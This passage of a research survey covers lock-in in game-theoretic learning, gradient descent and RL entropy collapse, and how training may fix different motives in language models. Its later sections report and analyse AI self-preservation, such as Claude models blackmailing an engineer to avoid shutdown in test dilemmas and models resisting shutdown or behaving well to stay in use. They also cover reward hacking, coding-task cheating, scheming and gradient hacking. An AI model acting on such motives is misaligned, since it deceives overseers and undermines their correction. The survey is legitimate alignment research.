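A single model has no population, but similar arithmetic applies if only a long series of unlucky samples can push its policy over a boundary. The smaller the training steps, the longer that series has to be.

### What shortens the wait

Each student in the dormitory responds to all the others. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines the outcome in large populations of this kind, but that the risk-dominant option may take over much sooner when players interact with only a few neighbours.

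Suppose the 40 students sit in a circle, and each needs a computer that matches those of their two neighbours. A student with one neighbour of each kind prefers the better computer, which gives an average payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. If two adjacent students mutate to the better computer, they both keep it, and the students on either side switch to it. The group grows by two students per period, so without further mutations it fills the circle in 19 periods. At a mutation rate of 10 per cent, an adjacent pair mutates about once every three periods, so the wait falls from 54,000 periods to a few dozen at most. A group with the worse computer doesn't spread this way, because a student at its edge has one neighbour of each kind and switches back.

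*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes how a new behaviour generally takes hold in small close-knit groups and then spreads. Ellison's *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…* (2000) adds that change is faster when a population can pause at stable states along the way. The same may be true of a trained model. If its habits in different situations are each stable on their own, they could change one at a time, whereas a habit that every situation helps to support would be much harder to change.

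Noisier learning also shortens the wait. In the model of Binmore and Samuelson, players occasionally compare their latest payoff, which includes a random element, with a fixed aspiration level. Those who fall short abandon their strategy and copy a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of copying wrongly. When everyone plays the same strategy, only a copying error can bring back the other one. A single error can start a switch, because bad luck can then lead more players to abandon the common strategy and copy the other one. With 100 players, 33 of whom must switch, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the average wait is about 3 × 10^5 periods, compared with about 1.7 × 10^72 in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

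Noisy learning can also change which equilibrium is favoured in the long run. A large burst of mutations can carry players out of a basin all at once, so only the basin's width matters. When players leave gradually through mistakes, learning keeps pulling them back, so the strength of that pull matters too. In one example, players who choose X never abandon it if everyone else plays X, and abandon it 75 per cent of the time if everyone else plays Y. Players who choose Y abandon it 25 per cent of the time if everyone else plays X, and 50 per cent of the time if everyone else plays Y. The two basins are equally wide, but X is so much harder to leave that its long-run share exceeds Y's by a factor of roughly (4/3)^N, or about 3 trillion for 100 players.

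A policy-gradient learner is more like these players than like the students in the dormitory, because its policy also changes in many small, noisy steps. It should therefore escape more easily than mutation counts suggest, as long as it still samples the alternative.

### Noise that fades

Kandori, Mailath and Rob kept the population and the mutation rate constant, while Sandholm and Pauzner let the population grow, with new members choosing the best reply to what the others are doing. As the population grows, jumps between basins become less likely. If the chances of a jump in each period add up to a finite total, only finitely many jumps will happen, and the population settles on one equilibrium for good.

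The critical rate of growth is logarithmic, which is very slow. For the dormitory at a mutation rate of 10 per cent, their formulas give three cases, where t is the number of periods so far:

- If the population grows without limit but more slowly than about 1.07 ln t, the students keep switching forever, but the chance of finding them with the better computer approaches 100 per cent.
- If it grows at a rate between 1.07 ln t and 4.97 ln t, they eventually settle on the better computer and never leave it.
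- If it grows faster than 4.97 ln t, they settle permanently on one of the computers, and it can be either.

After a million periods, 4.97 ln t is only about 69 students. Sandholm and Pauzner also prove that if the population grows logarithmically or faster, the chance that it never leaves its first basin approaches 100 per cent as the mutation rate goes to zero.

A mutation rate that falls over time has the same effect in a population of constant size. Suppose it takes k simultaneous mutations to leave the wrong equilibrium. The chance of a jump is then roughly proportional to the mutation rate to the power k, and these chances add up to infinity only if the rate falls no faster than t^(−1/k). This is the condition under which slow cooling still finds the selected state. With ten students k is 4, so a rate that falls like t^(−1/4) is just slow enough to guarantee that they end up with the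 better computer. (If the rate falls even more slowly than t^(−1/7), they never settle at all, though they spend more and more of their time with the better one.)

The guarantee is of little practical use because the mutation rate has to fall so slowly. A rate of exactly t^(−1/4) takes 100 million periods to fall to 1 per cent. With 40 students, k is 14, so the rate is t^(−1/14) and takes 10^28 periods to fall that far. Any schedule that finishes in a reasonable time lowers the rate fast enough to make lock-in possible.

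Many reinforcement learners explore less as training goes on. This matches a falling mutation rate exactly if each learner departs from its best reply with a scheduled probability and otherwise responds immediately to what the others do. Q-learners with a scheduled exploration rate are a close match, although they respond gradually and rely on estimates. A softmax policy is a looser match because its exploration depends on what it has learned, not on a schedule.

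The comparison is looser still for a falling learning rate. The mutation rate in the dormitory controls only the noise, while a learning rate also controls how quickly the learner improves. If the steps shrink so fast that their total is finite, the learner may stop before it reaches any equilibrium. A smaller learning rate is more like a larger population, because both average out more of the noise.

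### Waiting times in gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. It uses a random batch of data to estimate which change in the network's parameters would most quickly reduce the loss, a measure of error, and then moves the parameters a short distance in that direction. If the step size η shrinks suitably over time, the parameters converge, usually to a local minimum, but if η is constant, they keep moving.

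In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) studied this wandering with the method of Freidlin and Wentzell, which Kandori, Mailath and Rob had used to count mutations. They proved that the share of time spent near each minimum is roughly proportional to e^(−E/η), where η is the step size and the energy E depends on both the loss and the noise. The step size acts like a temperature, and when it is small, the process spends nearly all its time near the minimum with the lowest energy. That minimum may not have the lowest loss, because noise can be weaker in one valley than in another. Bergin and Lipman's objection about unequal mutation rates thus has a parallel in gradient descent.

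A year later, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues proved in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) that the average number of steps to reach the lowest loss is roughly e^(E/η), where E now measures the hardest climb the process may face on the way. They tested the formula on a function with three minima, with 500 runs at each step size. Some runs went straight from the starting valley to the lowest one. Others first fell into a third valley, deeper than the one they had left, and took so long to escape that they dominated the average. The logarithm of the average number of steps rose almost linearly with 1/η, as the theory predicts.

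Because of the exponential, the wait depends strongly on the step size. If escaping a valley takes 1,000 steps, halving the step size raises the wait to about a million steps, and cutting it to a tenth raises the wait to about 10^30. The summing argument for mutations also gives a rough limit on cooling here, which is that η can fall no faster than E/ln t if escapes are to continue. In this example, the step size would still have to be at least half its original value after a million steps. Developers who reduce it almost to zero by the end of training are cooling far too fast to expect further escapes.

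These theorems only partly apply to reinforcement learning. They assume that the landscape is fixed, that some noise acts in every direction everywhere, and that the loss rises without limit far from the centre. A policy gradient with a fixed reward meets the first assumption. But as a softmax policy approaches certainty, its sampling noise disappears and its average reward levels off, so the other two assumptions fail. A reinforcement learner that has nearly settled may therefore be harder to dislodge than the formula implies. If developers retrain the reward model along the way, the landscape also changes, which could make it easier or harder for the learner to leave.

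### Raising and lowering exploration

A run can also leave its equilibrium because the equilibrium disappears. Smooth Q-learning adds an exploration term to the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i [(r_i − r̄) − T(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j)],

where x_i is the probability of option i, r_i its reward, r̄ the average reward and T the exploration rate. The first part favours options with above-average rewards, and the second pulls the policy towards an even mixture. At a resting point, each option's probability is proportional to e^(r_i/T).

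Suppose two learners play a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, and both have an exploration rate T of 0.2. Their behaviour stops changing when both hunt stag 99 per cent of the time, 83 per cent of the time, or almost never. The first and last of these states are stable, and the middle one is the boundary between them. As T rises, the stag state and the boundary move closer together. They meet and vanish at about 0.28, and learners that were hunting stag switch to hunting hare almost all the time. Lowering T to 0.2 brings the stag state back, but the learners keep hunting hare because they are now on the other side of the boundary.

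This dependence on past settings is called *hysteresis*. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) proposes using it to improve outcomes. In the paper's example, the two players receive 10 and 2 if both choose the first option, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The first player initially chooses the first option 5 per cent of the time. The designer raises that player's exploration rate until only one resting point remains, then lowers the rate to its original value. The player now chooses the first option 99.7 per cent of the time, and the pair's total payoff is higher than before.

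The outcome of a burst of exploration depends on the game. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* proves that a burst can raise or lower the learners' eventual payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. When each player prefers a different equilibrium, the result may also depend on when and how strongly each one explores. But in a game with ten actions per player, a single cycle of exploration led learners from 100 different starting points to the same result. They first settled at various equilibria, moved to an even mixture of actions when exploration peaked, and then all reached the best equilibrium. This fits an earlier finding in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) that only one stable state remains above a critical exploration rate.

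Such a cycle could make training more repeatable, but it would temporarily erase much of what the learners know. It does not help when the options are equally good, as they are for the earlier model that earns reward for agreeing with itself and has ten possible answers. Under smooth Q-learning, a dominant answer and an even spread are both stable when T is between 0.10 and about 0.22. (The upper limit was 0.28 with the earlier exploration term, which has a different form.) Raising T from 0.2 to 0.3 and back again moves a collapsed model to the even spread. If T then drops below 0.10, one answer takes over again. Because the answers have almost equal shares by then, the winner can differ from run to run by chance.

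### Entropy loss in language models

Developers often use entropy to track how much a language model explores. At each token (a word or part of a word), the entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines a policy's entropy as the average of this value over the tokens in its answers.

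*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. For a choice between two tokens, that is like the odds moving from about 95:5 to about 99:1. The cause is the usual feedback loop between what a model tries and what training reinforces. *STARE* (2026) describes this loss of entropy as a common problem with GRPO and similar methods. The answers to each question become so alike that the model can learn little from them, which limits how long training remains useful.

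The number of samples also limits recovery. A run that makes eight passes through its problems and draws 16 answers each time sees 128 answers per problem. If the model uses a strategy once in 10,000 answers, the chance that the strategy comes up for a given problem is about 1 per cent. It would probably have to come up several times to regain a substantial share. The lock-in is not permanent, because the model still gives the strategy a positive probability, but recovery is unlikely in a run of that length.

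Small reductions in entropy matter more in long tasks. An agent that makes its usual choice with 99 per cent probability at each of 75 steps departs from its usual path in 53 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it departs in 7 per cent.

A model should become more certain as it learns what works, so low entropy is not always a sign of trouble. A model with rising entropy may be losing a useful skill without finding a better one. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy rose sharply as the reward began to collapse, for both models and datasets tested. Training was more stable when the researchers held back updates they expected to raise entropy, and the collapse came sooner when they held back updates they expected to lower it.

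### Whether a stuck run can recover

Some remedies are meant to prevent the loss of entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that traced the speed of the loss to the clipping limit, the number of updates made on old answers, and the variety of the training data. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO tends to lose entropy, while DAPO and GSPO partly preserve it. Methods designed to preserve entropy improved results on mathematics and app-use tasks, and also helped models that learned one task after another. *STARE* reports that sampling answers more randomly delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

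In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to rescue a training run after it had begun to collapse. They were training a research agent that could use search engines and other tools for up to 75 turns. They diagnosed a collapse only when entropy kept falling and the reward had stopped improving. They then restored the model and the state of the training algorithm from the last checkpoint before the collapse, and continued with a stronger reward for entropy and a lower learning rate.

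The agent's test scores kept improving after the restart. But this was one run, and Tai and colleagues also let the agent use more tool turns as training progressed, so the extra exploration may not explain all of the gain. They didn't reward entropy heavily from the start because an untrained agent already explores a lot, and more randomness could stop it from building on its first successes. The analysis of models rewarded for agreeing with themselves instead favors encouraging exploration early, when less of it is needed to prevent a collapse than later. The difference may be that the research agent must learn a difficult skill before its exploration is very useful.

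Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids the stuck state but does not show that a model could escape from it. When d'Aliberti and colleagues gave their smallest model 50 per cent more training after its strategies had collapsed, it recovered little of the lost variety. A rollback also preserves whatever the run had learned before the checkpoint, so two runs that had already picked up different habits could both recover their entropy and still keep those habits.

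## From stable behaviour to stable values

Two training runs can produce the same stable behaviour for different reasons, and those reasons may matter only when the models face new situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two copies of one language model. One copy trained on synthetic documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both then trained on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

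The copies differed on other subjects. When choosing between works of art or means of transport, the copy trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred the cheaper item. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. These results are averages over four seeds. Each value extended less to other subjects in models trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts, so identical training data strengthened two different values. However, Li and colleagues planted the difference and used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Their result shows that the same fine-tuning can leave different values hidden, but not that chance alone produces them.

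Under the general definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training is ambiguous between the objective that developers reward, U, and some other goal, Ũ, if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. An agent can then learn Ũ and earn full reward during training, but do very badly by U in a situation that training left out.

### The behavioral selection model

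*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* addresses which of the goals that fit the training a model will acquire. It starts from *cognitive patterns*, computations inside a model that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much it changes those actions. In principle, researchers could estimate this by removing the pattern and measuring how much the action probabilities change. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns whose actions earn reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some outcome.

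The essay's main example is a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests its code passes to a score from a reward model. Its causal graph runs roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-run effects on the world

We can judge how strongly training favours a motive by placing its goal on the graph and checking whether pursuing that goal would also raise the pattern's influence. The goal doesn't have to cause reward itself. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, so training reinforces the motive. If it can edit the file, it gains no influence by doing so, because training doesn't use the file.

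Three families of motive can do as well as possible on this graph. *Fitness-seekers* aim at their own influence or at a close cause of it, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at something that influence would later make possible, which may be almost any long-term goal. The deceptively aligned model in Hubinger's argument is a schemer. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model in conversation, that add up to high reward across the training tasks.

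All of them may write the same code in training. They could part if developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful:

| Motive | Ordinary training task | Offer of reward for harm | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passes the tests | Accepts | Probably keeps doing what training would reward |
| Its own influence | Passes the tests | Declines, so as to stay in use | Tries to remain in use |
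| A long-term goal | Passes the tests | Probably declines, for the same reason | Seeks power to pursue the goal |
| Many narrow drives | Passes the tests | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* draws a finer distinction between an agent that cares about the reward for a whole task and one whose actions each aim only at the reward that follows from that action. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of a task, so the two quantities are equal at every step and training cannot distinguish between the two aims. But an agent with the narrower aim might find it harder to coordinate a long plan against its developers.

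The motive that developers intend may not be among those that earn the most reward in training. For example, if one in ten tests is wrong, an agent that wants correct code will fail those tests, while one that wants reward will write whatever passes.

### Why selection leaves the choice open

The essay compares selection to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes the odds that earlier beliefs assigned. Under the replicator equation the comparison is exact. If motive i starts with share w_i(0) and earns a constant reward r_i, its share after training time t is proportional to

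w_i(0) · e^(r_i t).

The starting share acts as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Suppose the intended motive starts with a 90 per cent share and earns a reward of 0.9, while reward-seeking starts with 1 per cent and earns 1. Reward-seeking needs 45 units of training time to reach the same share as the intended motive, so a shorter run ends with the intended motive ahead even though it earns less. Motives that earn equal rewards keep their starting ratio, as equally good strategies do under the same equation.

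Something other than reward must therefore determine which of several motives that earn equal reward a model develops, and the possible factors favour different motives. Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming, because one goal covers every task. Speed may favour kludges, since a habit needs less reasoning than a plan. Disuse may count against scheming because, as Redwood Research points out, a schemer needs extra computation to recognise that reward matters only while it serves the long-term goal. If training never exercises that computation, it may fade, leaving a plain reward-seeker.

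Counting arguments favour scheming because so many different long-term goals would lead to it, but they depend on an assumption about how likely each goal is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) spells out the assumption behind one such argument, that an agent is equally likely to learn every reward function that performs optimally in training. Suppose 1,000 goals fit the training and 999 of them would lead an agent to resist shutdown. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the chance of resistance is 99.9 per cent. If the network is 10,000 times as likely to learn the remaining goal as any one of the others, the chance is about 9 per cent. Nobody can work out these odds from a list of possible goals, and a commenter on the behavioral selection essay made much the same objection.

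The path of training can also determine a model's motives, so two runs with the same reward could end up with different ones. In the essay's example, a model tries a way of cheating early on, gets caught and penalised a few times, and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. The essay concedes that its causal model will be of little help if training often works like this, because a single causal graph leaves out how each update depends on the patterns already present.

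### Neutral drift

When types are equally fit, their shares of a population change only because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Biologists call this *neutral drift*. In a population of fixed size N, a type with k members eventually takes over with probability k/N. Equally rewarded strategies behave in much the same way under Cross's rule.

Training can drift between strategies, but it can drift between motives only if the motives affect what the model writes. Suppose a model is a mixture of two motives with an adjustable share for each, and both produce exactly the same outputs on every training task. Changing the shares would not change the probability of any output, so the policy gradient with respect to the shares is zero and lucky samples cannot change them. In language models that reason in words, motives often differ in what they make the model write, such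 as the reasoning before the same answer, so drift can begin.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* describes experiments on models built as mixtures of this kind. One mixture had three habits, with cut-offs at 2024, 2025 and 2026. Under each habit, the model answered questions labelled with years up to the cut-off, refused later ones and named the habit in its output. Of the initial training transcripts, 80 per cent came from the 2024 habit, 15 per cent from the 2025 habit and 5 per cent from the 2026 habit. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, where the 2025 and 2026 habits were equally fit.

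The 2025 habit started ahead and ended up producing 81 per cent of the model's answers. It would have produced 75 per cent if the model had kept the transcripts' three-to-one ratio. The small excess might reflect the amplification that an ordinary softmax gradient predicts, but the model's starting ratio may not have matched the transcripts exactly. Nobody could have told from scores on 2025 questions which habit had become more common, although one of them meant refusing every question from 2026. Further training on 2026 questions, where only one habit was rewarded, raised that habit's share to 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

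A trait that isn't rewarded can also spread if it is tied to one that is. Geneticists call the equivalent process in genes hitchhiking. In another experiment from the same paper, a model was given multiple-choice questions under one of two labels, A or B. When it reasoned in English, it answered under label A and refused under B. When it reasoned in Chinese, it did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded only correct final answers under label B. Over three seeds, the average share of reasoning in Chinese rose from 42 to 97 per cent under B, and from 40 to 95 per cent under A. Accuracy rose from 38 to 87 per cent under B and fell from 55 to 11 per cent under A, on the same kind of question. The link between language and refusal was artificial, but the experiment shows how a disposition that the reward does not target can come to govern a model's behaviour in other contexts.

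### Can a motive stabilise itself?

On-policy training updates a model using its own behaviour. Because a model's motives affect that behaviour, a motive can influence the evidence that would change it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes a model's exploration of actions from its exploration of reasons for acting and ways of seeing itself. Reward constrains the reasons much less than the actions, because a model can take the same successful action for many reasons. The essay warns that this could let a capable model influence its own training if developers don't shape its exploration of motives first.

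Avoidance is the simplest way for a motive to last. Suppose a model dislikes some kind of action and takes it, on average, once in 100,000 answers. In a run of 50,000 answers, there is a 61 per cent chance that the action never comes up. The reward it would have earned then has no effect on the model, and the dislike survives untested, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. This can happen without the model planning to protect its values. The same mechanism can preserve an aversion to cheating or to useful work.

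*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* offers a more ambitious hypothesis about Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. It proposes that the model often explained its good intentions while doing a task, and that training reinforced those intentions along with the successful answer. The model would thus have influenced its own training updates, which is called gradient hacking.

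Training strengthens a stated motive only if the motive appears more often in the better answers, perhaps because a model that dwells on its purpose stays on task. Under GRPO, for instance, the positive and negative scores within a group cancel out, so if every answer in the group declares the same good intentions, the updates that strengthen the declaration roughly balance those that weaken it.

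*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* reports an early test in which training another model, GPT-4.1, towards a particular character produced the same habit of explaining its motives. This makes the first step of the hypothesis more plausible, but doesn't show whether the habit then strengthened the motives behind it. The post also describes the result as a deep "basin" of alignment, but a basin in the game-theoretic sense would require evidence that models with weaker versions of the motive also move towards it in training.

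### Types or degrees

Redwood Research expects the boundaries between its types, such as reward-seekers and schemers, to be blurry, although the names suggest separate valleys. Brown and Young's maze agents look more like points on a continuum. Brown and Young could predict the agents' preferences with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, even though the networks had 4.8 million parameters. In the simplest version of their model, an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and training on an object adjusts those numbers only until its value reaches a target.

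Suppose the target is 4 and an agent learns about colour and shape equally fast. If it first trains on red crosses, it ends that training with values of 2 for red and 2 for cross. A blue cross is then already worth 2, so training on blue crosses adds only 1 to blue and 1 to cross. Red crosses end up worth 5 and blue crosses 4. Reversing the order of training reverses these values. Under Brown and Young's choice formula, both agents reach either object at least 98 per cent of the time when it is alone in the maze. When both objects are present and an agent chooses one of them, it picks the kind it trained on first 73 per cent of the time.

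Training history still matters in this model, even though no barrier separates two distinct outcomes. Many combinations of numbers give the trained object its target value, and once training reaches one of them, nothing pushes the agent towards another. Differences between agents therefore persist, but they are differences of degree, as in a Pólya urn. They may also be small. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' preferences almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

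### What pretraining may already have settled

If a model acquires most of its motives from human text before reinforcement learning begins, runs that start from the same pretrained model will share those motives. Earlier Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this misbehaviour to pretraining. The behavioral selection essay observes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, which leaves their behaviour close to that of the pretrained model.

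Later training can still change how a model's behaviour generalises. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on examples of good conduct in such dilemmas, which lowered its rate of misconduct in tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the same responses to include the reasons for acting well, without changing the final actions, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these reasons, so two runs could in principle reinforce different ones. This is less likely when pretraining has made the model much more likely to use one set of reasons than any other, but that protection may weaken as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning.

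### Selection after training

Developers also test finished models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. This selection can remove a motive that shows in a model's behaviour. But it may also favour a model that behaves well in order to stay in use, and training repeatedly against the same warning signs may only teach a model to hide them.

Deployment may then alter motives that training left in place. The behavioral selection essay describes a scenario in which many copies of a model read and write a shared memory. Notes that lead the copies to preserve and repeat them would spread, whatever the original reward was. This could make the values of two models with the same weights diverge, or make the values of two models that start with different ones converge. A commenter adds that powerful systems may reflect on their motives and revise them, which the causal graph leaves out. If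 these effects are strong, a difference that reinforcement learning locks in may not last long after training.

### Are these values at all?

One can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of something, even if that is only the action the model takes in each situation. The behavioral selection essay accepts this and uses motives to predict what a model does, without claiming that the model contains anything like a desire. Calling a disposition a value is therefore informative only if that description predicts choices in new situations better than a list of past actions would.

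Brown and Young's ten numbers pass that test in mazes. After fitting their method to agents trained on one object, they could predict the preferences of agents trained on two. For language models, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' reports of their motivation correlated with their behaviour, and that motivational framings systematically shifted their responses. The study does not establish whether these patterns come from pretraining or later stages, so they are not yet evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

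A disposition can also be real but limited to some contexts. The behavioral selection essay mentions a model from Anthropic's research that tried to cheat in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Models from two training runs could differ permanently in how they behave in coding tasks and still favour the same things everywhere else.

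## Whether learned values are reproducible

When developers repeat a training run, the new result can match the old one in several ways:

- The runs earn the same score.
- The runs behave alike in the situations they visit.
- The runs behave alike in new situations, including ones that training left out.
- The recipe produces the same spread of outcomes each time somebody carries out a large set of runs.

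These are four grades of reproducibility, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for another. Two coding agents can earn the same score by different methods, and agents that act alike in training can have hidden motives that make them behave differently outside it. The last grade describes the recipe as a whole. If 80 per cent of runs produce one habit and 20 per cent another, nobody can be sure which one a single run will produce, but a second laboratory that finds the same split has reproduced the recipe's overall result.

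A claim about learned values is a claim about new situations, whereas most comparisons of repeated runs report only scores. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* goes a step further and defines a measure for the situations that runs visit. It is the average of

D(π_i(s), π_j(s))

over pairs of runs i and j and over situations s, where π_i(s) is the set of action probabilities that run i has in situation s, and D is a measure of how far apart two such sets are. The same average over situations outside training would measure agreement in new situations. Either way, a recipe that always produces the same useless policy gets a perfect result, so the measure means little without the reward.

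### How many runs to compare

If an outcome occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Many studies use three seeds, so an outcome that occurs in 20 per cent of runs has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of not appearing in any of the three runs.

| Share of runs with the outcome | Chance that three runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
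|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Three runs without a problem are therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they rule out only problems that occur in more than 63 per cent of runs. Estimating how often a problem occurs takes more runs than seeing it once. If 3 runs out of 14 have the problem, the true share could plausibly be from 5 to 51 per cent.

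Comparing the average results of two recipes requires a different calculation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give the standard formula for the number of runs per recipe,

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the recipes. This many runs give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Their own runs had a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

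The estimate of σ came from only three runs, so it is very uncertain. The formula also works best when results scatter around one average. If most runs succeed and a few fail badly, the failure rate is more useful than the average.

### Reinforcement learning runs with similar scores

The scores of language-model agents can be quite repeatable across training runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning projects, using three seeds from the same checkpoint. When only the final outcome earned reward, the runs succeeded on 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent of tasks like those in training, and on 44, 42 and 43 per cent of less familiar ones. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds per method. Both versions of its own agent had standard deviations below 1.6 points, and no single seed changed which of the two came out ahead. As far as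 three runs can show, these results are consistent with training reaching a single outcome. But two models that each succeed on 48 per cent of tasks may succeed on different ones, or approach them differently.

Simulated robots that earn similar scores often behave differently. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on 18 control tasks with ten seeds each. Both standard algorithms earned high rewards, but action probabilities differed widely between runs. On the running task, one agent started with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium-sized hop before a larger jump.

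The paper's remedy makes the agents act more randomly until their reward estimates stabilize. Suppose two runs choose between the same two actions. The first estimates their rewards at 1.0 and 0.8, and the second at 0.8 and 1.0. If each action's probability is proportional to e^(estimate/α) and the temperature α is 0.05, the first run chooses the first action 98 per cent of the time and the second run only 2 per cent. At a temperature of 0.4, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent. The paper proves that if α is at least D/κ, where D is the largest difference between the two runs' estimates, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ.

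A run normally has no access to other runs' estimates, so the method, called QED, trains two estimators within each run and uses their disagreement as a stand-in for disagreement between runs. It raises the temperature where the two disagree and lowers it as they converge. QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and every run on the running task now began with a wide jump. For one of the two algorithms, it also cut the variation in reward by up to half. At the most consistent setting, average reward fell by about 5 per cent with that algorithm and by more than 10 per cent with the other.

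QED is good evidence that developers can make runs more alike without giving up much reward. It also suggests that the runs differed partly because they settled on an action before their estimates were reliable. But the average divergence doesn't show whether the original runs formed clusters or a continuous spread, and the researchers measured it on the training tasks.

Agents with similar training records can also differ in what they have learned. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach goals in an 8-by-8 environment. Two runs had success rates of 39 and 40 per cent during training, and 51 and 50 per cent towards the end, but 65 and 43 per cent in a separate evaluation. Across all seeds, evaluation success ranged from about 26 to 67 per cent with no obvious gap, which fits differences of degree better than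 a few distinct outcomes.

### A 50-seed study with two groups

Larger sets of runs can reveal clusters. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to treat a simulated patient whose symptoms usually get worse (*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*). Medicine gives temporary relief, while visiting certain gene sites in the right order makes the patient recover permanently, but an ordinary Q-learner has no record of which sites it has already visited.

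Corazza and colleagues ran this Q-learner with 50 seeds. The final rewards clustered tightly at the low end and spread widely above it. In 16 runs, the agent completed the sequence in at most 15 per cent of test episodes, while in half of the runs it did so in most episodes. The average across runs was 42 per cent, which describes few of them well. When the agent could observe its progress through the sequence, it learned to cure the patient in every run.

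The same Q-learner produced consistent results across runs in a second task, where a certain pattern of traffic signals permanently increases congestion. All 50 runs learned policies that usually triggered the pattern when the learner had no information about it, and all 50 learned to avoid it when that information was provided. The same learning rule can therefore lead to one outcome in one task and several in another, and agreement between runs doesn't mean the learned behaviour is right.

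Runs that fall into two groups at the end of training may not stay in them. Another learner in the study was a neural network that could see its last four observations. At the end of training, 68 per cent of its runs cured the patient in most episodes. But over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, 39 of the 50 runs fell at least once from curing the patient in at least 90 per cent of episodes to 20 per cent or less. Whether such a run looked like a success depended partly on when training stopped. To establish lock-in, researchers would have to continue the runs and check that they stay in the same group.

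### Values and reasoning across seeds

The runs that failed to cure the patient also earned less reward, so a developer could have identified them. Differences that leave the score almost unchanged are harder to notice. *Why2Speak* trained a model to decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation, and tested how much the decision depended on the content of its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral text of the same length, then measured how much more often the neutral text changed the decision.

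| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Also for relying on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The second reward seems to have worked better on average, but the three runs with the first reward differed by up to 0.18. A researcher who compared only the third seeds would have concluded that the first reward worked better. All six results were statistically significant when the researchers counted each test example as a separate observation. That method is sensible for testing whether one trained model relies on its reasoning, but the researchers argue that each training run should count as one observation when testing the effect of the reward. Three runs per reward are too few to tell whether the results form a continuous spread or several clusters.

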